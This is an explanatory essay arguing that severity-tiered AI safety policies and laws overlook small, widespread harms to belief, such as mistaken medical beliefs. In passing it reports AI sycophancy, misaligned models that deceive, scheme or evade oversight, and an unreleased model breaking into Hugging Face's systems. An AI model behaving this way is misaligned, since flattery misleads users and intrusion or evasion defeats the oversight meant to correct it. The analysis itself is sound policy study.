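# Why severity-tiered AI deployment policies neglect small, widespread harms to belief

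## What is a severity-tiered policy, and what is a diffuse harm to belief?

AI companies and legislators restrict AI models mainly through *severity-tiered policies*, which tie a model's testing, safeguards or release to the severity of the worst harm it could cause or help someone cause. These harms are catastrophes, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. One objection to these policies is that they overlook harm spread thinly across many people. More than a billion people now ask AI assistants questions. If the answers leave even a small share of them wrong about something that matters, the total harm could be large even though no single case would look like an emergency.

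### From a catastrophe to a release decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that AI companies had published by December 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company published one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. The policies differ considerably and companies revise them, but most follow the same order of reasoning.

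A company starts from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works backwards. It first describes a plausible path to the catastrophe, called a "threat model". For example, a person with a science degree but no laboratory experience might get step-by-step help from an AI model. The company then asks what the model would have to be able to do to make that path possible. That level of ability is a *capability threshold*, which triggers safeguards once testing shows that the model has reached it. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds.

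Experts then write questions about the difficult steps and compare the model's answers with those of specialists, or the company runs an "uplift trial", which measures how much further novices get with the model's help. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test would make the model look safer than it is. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must protect it from theft and limit what users can get out of it. If those protections are inadequate, nine of the policies commit the company to holding back the release, and eight commit it to halting development.

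A severity-tiered policy sets stricter requirements for more dangerous models. At OpenAI, for instance, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. California's Senate Bill 53 puts the same approach into law by requiring large developers to publish how they define their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

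This approach suits a harm that must not happen even once. Nobody can recall a pathogen after it spreads, so it makes sense to check a model for the dangerous ability before release. But such a rule also needs a *severity floor*, the smallest harm it counts, which might be 50 deaths. It may also contain a *single-incident clause*, which counts deaths or losses only if they arise from one event. Both are natural choices for epidemics and power grid failures, but they can exclude harm that arrives one person at a time.

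### What can go wrong with a belief

*Epistemic harm* is damage to what people believe, to how well their confidence fits the evidence, or to their ability to form beliefs for themselves. In practice, these kinds of damage can occur separately.

The most obvious harm to belief is a false belief. For example, someone asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together and wrongly concludes that they are. Misplaced confidence is harder to spot, because the belief itself may be true and a fact-checker who read the conversation might find nothing to correct. A person may be right that a medicine is usually safe with alcohol but more certain than the evidence warrants, and so never mention a liver condition to the pharmacist.

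A user's views can also narrow even when each answer is defensible. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible reading without breaking any content rule. Over many sessions, though, it keeps endorsing the same account, and the user finds the alternatives harder to take seriously. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. Dependence is a separate harm, because a dependent user may hold only true beliefs as long as the assistant is right and available, but has become less able to notice when it is wrong.

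Because of these differences, each harm has to be measured differently. A researcher can find false beliefs by comparing them with the facts, and misplaced confidence by checking how often people are right when they say they are sure. To detect narrowing, the researcher has to track the range of views a person will consider over time. Dependence may show up only when the person loses access to the assistant. A single accuracy score for the model's answers would capture at best the false beliefs, and only indirectly, because what a user comes to believe can differ from what the answer said.

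Not every change of belief does damage, since advice is meant to change beliefs. An assistant may, for example, make a needlessly timid person more confident. Li and colleagues therefore insist that an assessment must name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI. That requires a *counterfactual baseline*, which is what people would have believed or done without the AI system. A wrong answer about a medicine does less damage if the user would otherwise have trusted an equally wrong web page, and more if the user would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist.

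*Diffuse harm* is harm spread so thinly over people or time that no single case looks serious. *Aggregate harm* is the total harm to everyone affected. A diffuse harm can be trivial or enormous in aggregate.

### Campaigns, and distortion that nobody intends

People who worry about AI and belief often imagine a government or political operative using a model to write thousands of tailored messages that shift votes before an election. The policies' term for this is *harmful manipulation*, the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways, usually by a deliberate actor. It is a minor part of the policies. METR lists advanced persuasion among the abilities that only some companies evaluate, and describes it as malicious actors manipulating people on a large scale.

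Distortion can also happen without anyone wanting people to believe something false. A company that trains a model to give answers users like may end up with one that agrees with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model may also state a guess as confidently as a settled fact, or leave out a caveat because people like short answers. On social media, ranking systems built to hold attention can already shape what people see without anyone intending the outcome. Li and colleagues think an AI assistant's style, memory and commercial objectives could work in a similar way.

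A policy that covers influence campaigns may miss unintended distortion because of what the tests measure. A test for manipulation typically tells the model to persuade people and records how much their views change, so it measures ability under instruction. Unintended distortion depends on what the model does by default, in ordinary conversations where nobody has asked it to persuade anyone. A model could be bad at persuading on instruction and still mislead people about their medicines, because people who come to it for an answer are ready to accept one. The remedies also differ. A company can find and close the accounts behind an influence operation, but closing accounts does not help when the model misleads an ordinary user who asks about a headache.

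### How many people are exposed

*Exposure* means how many people meet a given influence, and how often. For AI assistants it is now very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. According to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a month later that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. Adding the two numbers would not give a total number of users, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both products.

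Health questions make up a good part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reports that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, based on de-identified conversations. By July, OpenAI's figure had risen to more than 300 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese technology news item.

A widely used model need not have dangerous abilities. On the day of Alphabet's announcement, Google also presented Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model, and offered it at first only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Rijo also reports that people with free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite since October 9, when they lost access to the Flash and Pro models. So the model that reaches the most people may well be one of the least capable that a company offers.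 A test for catastrophic abilities is unlikely to flag such a model, even if the test works as intended.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following case is invented. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any real assistant's behavior.

Suppose 100 million people a year ask an assistant about a medicine, and 2% of them come away with a mistaken belief they would not otherwise have held. Of that 2%, 1 in 1,000 acts on the belief and suffers serious harm, such as a bad drug interaction.

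100,000,000 × 0.02 = 2,000,000 mistaken beliefs

2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 serious harms

A figure of 100 million people a year is plausible, given what OpenAI reports about health questions. Each person's risk of serious harm is tiny, at 1 in 50,000 (2,000 cases among 100 million people). If researchers followed 10,000 of these people for a year, they would expect to find about 200 mistaken beliefs and, most probably, no serious harm. The 2,000 cases would occur five or six a day, in different towns and countries, and a doctor who treats one has no particular reason to connect it with the others.

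Each event in the example harms only one person, so a single-incident clause would exclude all 2,000 cases even if the severity floor were as low as two people. A single explosion that injured 2,000 people would count, even with a floor of 50, because it would exceed that floor by a factor of 40.

The result depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If only 1 in 100,000 mistaken believers came to serious harm, the total would be 20 people instead of 2,000. The count also leaves out people whose mistaken beliefs the assistant corrects. If it corrected a mistaken belief that another 3% of users held about their medicine, there would be a million fewer mistaken beliefs overall, but the 2,000 injured people would be no better off. The other 1,998,000 mistaken believers in the example come to no serious harm, and reasonable people disagree about whether their errors should count at all.

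### Structural and accumulative risk

The idea that AI might cause harm without misuse or malfunction predates ChatGPT. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unintended. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the circumstances in which people act. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so, on one prominent but disputed reading, helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended. They suggest that it can be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope was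 so steep than what set the avalanche off.

Their AI cases concern nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopoly, jobs and privacy, but not belief. Structural harm also differs from diffuse harm. A structural cause can lead to a single huge event, as in their case of a nuclear war that begins because AI has made each side's missiles easier to find. An assistant's plain error about a medicine would count as an accident in their scheme. But their warning that a search for culprits and malfunctions will miss some harms also applies to diffuse harms to belief.

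Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, came closer by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risk. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. Most writers had pictured them as sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, took a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Her accumulative hypothesis describes another route, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact, society loses its resilience, and eventually a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. In her main scenario, set in 2040, one of the disruptions is epistemic. Synthetic material has become so hard to tell from authentic records that the shared means of checking a claim stop working.

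In Kasirzadeh's argument, however, small harms matter because they accumulate into a catastrophe. Diffuse harm to belief is a concern even if it doesn't lead to one. Two thousand medicine injuries a year would not bring down a civilisation, and they need not interact or cross a tipping point to matter. This concern is easier to defend than her hypothesis because it requires no forecast of collapse, but it also provides no grounds for claiming existential stakes. Li and colleagues, who build on her work, fall somewhere between the two. They warn that a focus on vivid catastrophes leads people to underestimate harm that builds up through daily use.

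### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim at issue is that severity-tiered policies systematically miss aggregate epistemic harm. A company could follow its policy to the letter while a large total of such harm built up uncounted. The omission is supposed to be systematic because it follows from the design, with its floors, incidents and tests of ability, rather than from an oversight in one company's document.

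The claim would fail at once if the policies already counted totals, or if they treated unintended distortion as a risk in its own right. Reading them can settle that. It would lose most of its interest if AI assistants, measured against what people would otherwise have consulted, left them better informed in nearly every area that matters. It would also weaken if the errors were small and scattered in all directions, at least for outcomes such as elections that depend on where opinion lies on average. (Scattered errors about medicines are no comfort, since one patient's needless caution does not undo another's overdose.)

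The harm in the medicine example is serious for the 2,000 believers who are injured. Someone could accept all the numbers and still object that many trivial wrongs do not add up to a serious one, but this objection has some force only for the 1,998,000 believers who are unharmed.

Company staff and legislators are most likely to reply that severity tiers exist to prevent catastrophes, and that consumer law, medicines regulators or *post-deployment monitoring* (measuring a system's behaviour and effects after release) can deal with other harms. If so, leaving diffuse harm out of the tiers is no more a fault than leaving food poisoning out of a fire code. But this defence works only if some other body is measuring the harm and can act on what it finds.

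## What do current policies count as harm, and what do they leave out?

Whether severity-tiered policies miss diffuse harm depends partly on their wording, which the companies publish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, version 2) sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) are the corresponding texts from two other large developers.

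In the invented example about medicine, mistaken beliefs seriously harm 2,000 of an assistant's 100 million users in a year. None of the four documents would require a company to test for this harm or to hold back a release because of it. The size of the total is enough to explain this only in Anthropic's case.

### How large a harm must be

The Preparedness Framework has the plainest definition of severe harm, which is "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not require the deaths and injuries to come from one event or occur within a set period. The 2,000 people in the example would therefore barely meet the threshold, and only if their injuries were grave. The economic damage would fall far short. Even at a hypothetical $1 million per injury, it would total $2 billion, 1% of the $200 billion needed to reach hundreds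 of billions.

This reading may be more generous than OpenAI intended. The company says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and the threats it describes are weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can oversee them. It gives no method for adding up separate injuries. But the definition does not rule out adding them up, so a critic would be wrong to say that the text excludes diffuse harm.

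OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". Its threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands, but the harm must come from one incident. Each incident in the medicine example has one victim, so the newer framework excludes the example even though its total meets the Preparedness Framework's higher threshold.

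OpenAI introduces the single-incident wording with "including", so it is formally one example of severe harm, and other severe harms could arguably qualify. But OpenAI gives no second number, and its procedure after release is also organised around incidents. Staff collect reports from automated monitoring, support tickets, regulators and the press, then decide whether each event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. If reports of the 2,000 injuries reached staff at all, they would arrive as separate complaints.

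Google's thresholds for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but give no number. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, which suits diffuse harm well. In the medicine example, the expected harm is 2,000 injuries, but we can't tell from the definition whether that is "severe scale".

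Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. For new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. The medicine example is too small to qualify. It would still be too small if every figure in it were a hundred times larger, because 200,000 injuries a year would be a public health disaster but would not destabilize global systems.

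### The laws behind the wording

OpenAI's figures of 50 and $1 billion follow California's Senate Bill 53. As enacted in 2025, the law covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. If one wrong answer about a medicine poisoned 2,000 people on the same afternoon, it would meet the single-incident requirement but still fall outside the definition, because a mistaken answer is none of these acts.

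European law covers a much wider range of harms. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them always to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and the other interests listed in the Act's definition.

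The medicine example fits this definition better than any other, because it involves both reach and public health. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act ties to the most advanced models. A company could argue that the example fails this requirement because ordinary models also give wrong answers about medicines. The effect of the open wording therefore depends on how companies apply it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company presents as the public summary of its compliance with the Code, currently addresses only the four named risks.

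### OpenAI's other criteria

OpenAI makes a risk a "Tracked Category" only if it is severe, plausible, measurable, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these five criteria. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these areas for each covered release and prepares safeguards against the risks.

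The medicine example meets OpenAI's plausibility criterion, which requires an identifiable causal path to the harm. A person gets a wrong answer, believes it, says nothing to the pharmacist and takes two drugs that interact.

The harm in the example does not easily meet the measurability criterion, which requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt *capability* evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. This harm depends on how often the model errs in ordinary use, how readily people believe it and how many of them ask. A more capable model might well make fewer mistakes, in which case its score would rise as the harm fell. OpenAI could measure the error rate, but an error rate is not a capability. Measuring what a model tends to do would have a precedent elsewhere in the document, though, since OpenAI studies whether models have the "ability and propensity" to underperform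 on safety tests.

A risk is net new if nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021. The 2,000 injuries are additional because the example counts only beliefs that people would not otherwise have held. But they are probably not net new, since enough people were already misreading web pages about medicines in 2021 to cause thousands of injuries. An advocate could try to argue that no single website had an assistant's reach.

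The last criterion is met when severe harm is felt as soon as it occurs, or is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A bad drug interaction is immediate for the person who suffers it, but the total of 2,000 injuries builds up over a year. If the company noticed the problem and corrected the model at the end of March, it would prevent about three quarters of the year's injuries.

So each injury in the example is immediate but not severe by OpenAI's definition, while the total is severe but not immediate, and the harm never meets both criteria at once. The same will be true of most harms that become large through repetition, because repetition takes time and time usually allows a remedy. OpenAI can fairly say that the immediacy criterion is meant to work this way, since a company has less need to stop a harm before release if it can stop it partway through. But the company can stop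 it partway through only if somebody is counting the cases.

### Tests built to find dangerous abilities

If OpenAI decided to track mistaken beliefs about medicines, its present test procedure would be a poor way to do it. Testers try to draw out a model's full abilities by using the highest settings, good supporting software and, where necessary, a special version of the model that almost never refuses. This is sensible for finding out whether a model could help to build a weapon. To find out how often people leave a conversation with a false belief, testers would need to use the ordinary product on its ordinary settings and phrase questions as worried people do.

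They would also need to test the models that most people use. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release externally. It also covers smaller updates and distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, if they show unexpectedly large gains in capability. If the original model did not reach the "High" level, a distilled version will generally need no further safety measures. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, since a copy is rarely more capable than the original. But a cheaper copy may be less accurate and serve far more people.

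OpenAI also sorts its safeguards by two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models that cause harm on their own. The medicine example fits neither well, because the user means well and the assistant is just wrong. The safeguards OpenAI lists for misaligned models target those that deceive, scheme or escape human oversight, though one could stretch "misaligned" to cover a model that agrees too readily with its users.

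Google similarly places harmful manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The medicine example has no threat actor. After a model's first release, Google repeats the full assessment only if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and only if the change could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. A later version could flatter users more or leave out more caveats without being more capable.

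The rule with the widest effect covers models that reach none of Google's levels. Google treats the risk from such a model as acceptable for further development and release, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a significant or severe risk. That inference is sound for pathogens, because a model that cannot help one person make a pathogen cannot help a million people do it. But it doesn't hold for mistaken answers, since the harm in the example comes from a 1 in 50,000 chance of injury and a very large number of users, with no special ability involved. Google does limit the rule to the risks its framework covers and says that its other responsibility practices deal with the rest, so "acceptable" does not mean that Google has examined every way the model might do harm.

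Google considers how widely it will release a model only when reviewing the safeguards on one that has reached a capability level. A small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one, so limited exposure can count in favour of releasing a dangerous model. But the rules don't cover a model that hasn't reached a level, however many people use it.

A threshold can also depend partly on what people use a model for. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The harm in that entry is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, not anything to do with medicines.

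### How persuasion left the Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked one risk that directly concerned belief, which was persuasion, and rated it on four levels from low to critical. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old definition of the critical level as content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model while its risk in a tracked area remained high. The second version, in April 2025, removed persuasion from the framework.

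OpenAI gave several reasons for excluding persuasion risks. It believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as technical standards and laws that help people trace where content came from. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It also states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail. The same sentence mentions the definition of severe harm, so OpenAI may have had severity in mind. If so, the argument is incomplete, because a propaganda campaign that set off ethnic violence could kill thousands.

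OpenAI also did not move persuasion to its "Research Categories", the list for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological capabilities there in the same revision, explaining that the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It gave no comparable explanation of why persuasion needed no further research within the framework.

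Mowshowitz concludes that the only technical ground he can find for leaving persuasion out is the criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agrees that there is good reason to leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts. But he objects that people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the change, and that a sufficiently persuasive model might also convince them that it was not especially persuasive. He thinks OpenAI is considering today's ordinary, reversible persuasion when it should be preparing for something stronger.

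The disagreement is about whether a changed belief can be corrected, which depends on the belief. Someone who is wrong about a drug interaction has good reason to welcome a correction and no attachment to the mistake. The user imagined in the previous section, whose assistant gradually reinforces the view that other people can't be trusted, is closer to what Mowshowitz fears, because that belief gives the user a reason to dismiss anyone who questions it. His argument is therefore stronger for narrowed views and dependence than for factual mistakes.

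Even restoring the old category would not have caught the harm in the medicine example. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to prepare for a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything. A test for that ability would not flag the assistant in the example, which leaves 2% of people mistaken without trying to.

### Manipulation in the 2026 documents

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026, as one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The word "strategic" alone makes this definition hard to apply to the example of someone misled about a medicine, because nobody in that example has a strategy.

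OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" because the area is so new. That cannot be the whole reason, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. A more substantial reason is its view that system-level measures such as post-deployment monitoring may deal with manipulation better than tests before release.

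Someone worried about diffuse harm might well agree, because mistaken beliefs arise in real conversations and a laboratory test will miss many of them. Whether monitoring catches them depends on what it looks for. OpenAI gives the example of an influence operation, and its list of tools includes threat intelligence, automated detection, human review and investigations. These tools suit a search for suspicious accounts. They would do little to reveal that ordinary users had formed mistaken beliefs about their tablets, unless OpenAI also asked users what they believed.

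Google goes further and sets a threshold. A model reaches it if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. Google labels this level exploratory too. Much of the wording could cover a diffuse harm, since it refers to beliefs as well as behaviour, decisions about medicines are plausibly a high-stakes context, and the baseline is a world without generative AI. The example does not meet the threshold because Google is looking for manipulative capability that someone misuses. It may also fall short on "substantially", if that describes how much a model can change each person's beliefs and behaviour, because 98% of the people in the example acquire no mistaken belief.

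In April 2026, Google added a set of thresholds below its main ones, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. In principle this is the most promising development in any of the documents, because lower thresholds can cover smaller harms. So far Google has set these levels only for weapons and for the risk of models undermining human control. It has set none for manipulation or cyberattacks, so the omission is not specific to harms to belief. Google says it may add levels for other risks as its understanding develops.

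Beside the manipulation threshold in its framework, Google says that the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself both count against costly precautions. These precautions protect a model's weights, the stored numbers that a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. Google argues that society would have more time to react to a stolen manipulative model than to some other stolen models. It still recommends the same level of protection for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. The remark does not relax the conditions for releasing a model, though out of context it can look like a decision that slow harm matters less.

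Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation of the public. Its table of thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation appears only as something a misaligned model might do. To show that a system will not commit sabotage, a developer may need evidence that it has no propensity "to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". A test for that propensity could reveal distortions that also affect ordinary conversations, although Anthropic includes it to assess the risk of sabotage.

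### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic's policy has also become less tiered. Earlier editions defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. The company still uses the term for its current protections, but it now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that small groups of users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

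An assessment of overall risk could, in principle, count more harms than a checklist does. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. The company says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. Taken literally, that would mean counting the 2,000 people injured through a mistaken belief, as well as everyone whose mistaken belief the assistant had corrected. But the reports deal with catastrophic risks, so only those are weighed against the benefits. The benefits are not restricted in the same way, which biases the comparison towards release.

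Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. OpenAI and Google make similar statements about their wider safety work. The companies therefore left diffuse harm out of the tiers deliberately, at least in general terms. Their statements identify which documents or teams are responsible for it, but do not commit anyone to measure the total diffuse harm or specify how large it would have to be before a company delayed a release.

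### Revisions since the summer of 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The news came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after OpenAI found that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

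The response shows how much action a severity tier can prompt. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Automated monitors now check models that use tools for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that can devote this much computing power to monitoring could evidently also measure some of what its users come to believe. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring and alignment across training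 and release, but doesn't include any such measurement.

The tracked categories have not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family that includes Astra, came out on 17 November and still assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The table sets out the terms that decide what each company policy counts, together with the Californian and European rules.

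| Policy or law | Unit of harm | Floor | Timing | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Deaths, grave injuries, economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No single-incident clause, but harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | Persuasion removed in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deaths, property damage or losses | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Single incident | A named risk without tiers |
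| Google, version 3.1 | For misuse, expected harm beyond a baseline without generative AI | "Severe scale", with no number | No single-incident clause | One exploratory threshold and no lower tracked level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems | No number | No single-incident clause | No threshold of its own |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Deaths, serious injuries, property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Single incident | Not among the listed kinds of conduct |
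| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society | Significant impact, with no number | No single-incident clause | One of four risks that signatories must assess |

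## Why does ranking harms by severity hide their total?

A severity-tiered policy can overlook a large total harm even when careful, honest people apply it, because it judges AI models by their worst outcome and never requires anyone to add up the harms. Ranking the same models by total harm can reverse their order.

### The worst outcome against the sum

A worst-case rule requires safeguards if the worst single outcome that a release could plausibly lead to exceeds the severity floor. A summed rule requires them if the release's total expected harm exceeds a limit. That total is the sum, over every way the release could do harm, of the probability times the number of people affected times the harm to each person.

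Suppose both rules use a limit of 50 serious injuries and are applied to three invented models. Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that injures 10,000 people at once. Model B is the assistant from the medicine example, which injures 2,000 people a year, one at a time. Model C has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone carry out the same attack as in model A.

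| Model | Injuries in the worst single event | Expected injuries per year | Worst-case rule | Summed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| B | 1 | 2,000 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| C | 10,000 | 100 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The rules agree only about model C. The summed rule allows model A because of a probability that nobody can check. If the true chance were 1 in 100, model A would be the same as model C. The worst-case rule requires only a judgement that the attack is plausible, which is a good reason to use it for rare attacks. Model B's injuries happen often enough to measure, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

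In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add up the damage from different types of cyberattack. For each type, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would happen without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year. Phishing, email fraud against businesses and common malware account for about $50 billion of that, or 73%. No single attack of these types comes near the $1 billion in damage that California's law requires from one incident, so a single-incident clause would exclude at least 73% of the modelled damage.

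These figures only illustrate a method. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and fitted them to a rough worldwide total of $500 billion a year. They acknowledge that the dominance of small attacks is a modelling choice. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which they think is most advanced against small attacks. If that help cancelled three quarters of the extra damage from small attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

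For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any limit. Even for cyberattacks, the lowest trigger they propose is a model's ability to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. They would keep that trigger even if the damage estimates changed.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies' frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A floor of 50 deaths sets how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. A company that wanted a rule limiting total harm would have to decide what to count and how much to accept.

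### Where a minor but near-certain harm lands on a risk matrix

Many organisations try to account for both severity and likelihood with a *risk matrix*, a grid with one on each axis. Each cell has a priority grade, often a colour from green (low) to red (high).

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", the highest likelihood category on the American military's MIL-STD-882C matrix. The first leak gets a medium grade because an ounce is a negligible spill, while the second gets a high grade because 10 pounds is at least marginal. But the first leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, over five times as much fuel as the second.

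*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that risk matrices can give higher ratings to smaller risks, where risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. Combinations of severity and likelihood with the same product lie on a curve, but a matrix's cells have straight sides, so no grid can match the ranking by risk exactly. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

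Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's main theorem, which applies to risk matrices that meet three conditions. Risks in red cells must be larger than risks in green ones. A small increase in severity and likelihood must not take a risk straight from green to red. Equal risks must have the same colour, as far as the grid allows. In such a matrix, the whole column for the least severe harms is green, however likely they are. It cannot contain a red cell, because it includes harms so slight that they amount to almost nothing even when certain.

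For example, on a three-by-three matrix where both scales run from 0 to 1, a harm with severity 0.3 and likelihood 0.95 is green and has a risk of 0.285. A harm with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.4 is yellow, although its risk is only 0.16.

Under the theorem, the whole row for the least likely harms is also green, however severe they are, so it doesn't single out minor harms. Many matrices in use don't meet Cox's conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a British defence matrix and one from the International Maritime Organization (IMO). *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) discusses one from the US Army. The table compares how these three matrices grade harms in two opposite corners.

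| Matrix | Most likely, least severe | Least likely, most severe |
|---|---|---|
| US MIL-STD-882C | Medium | Medium |
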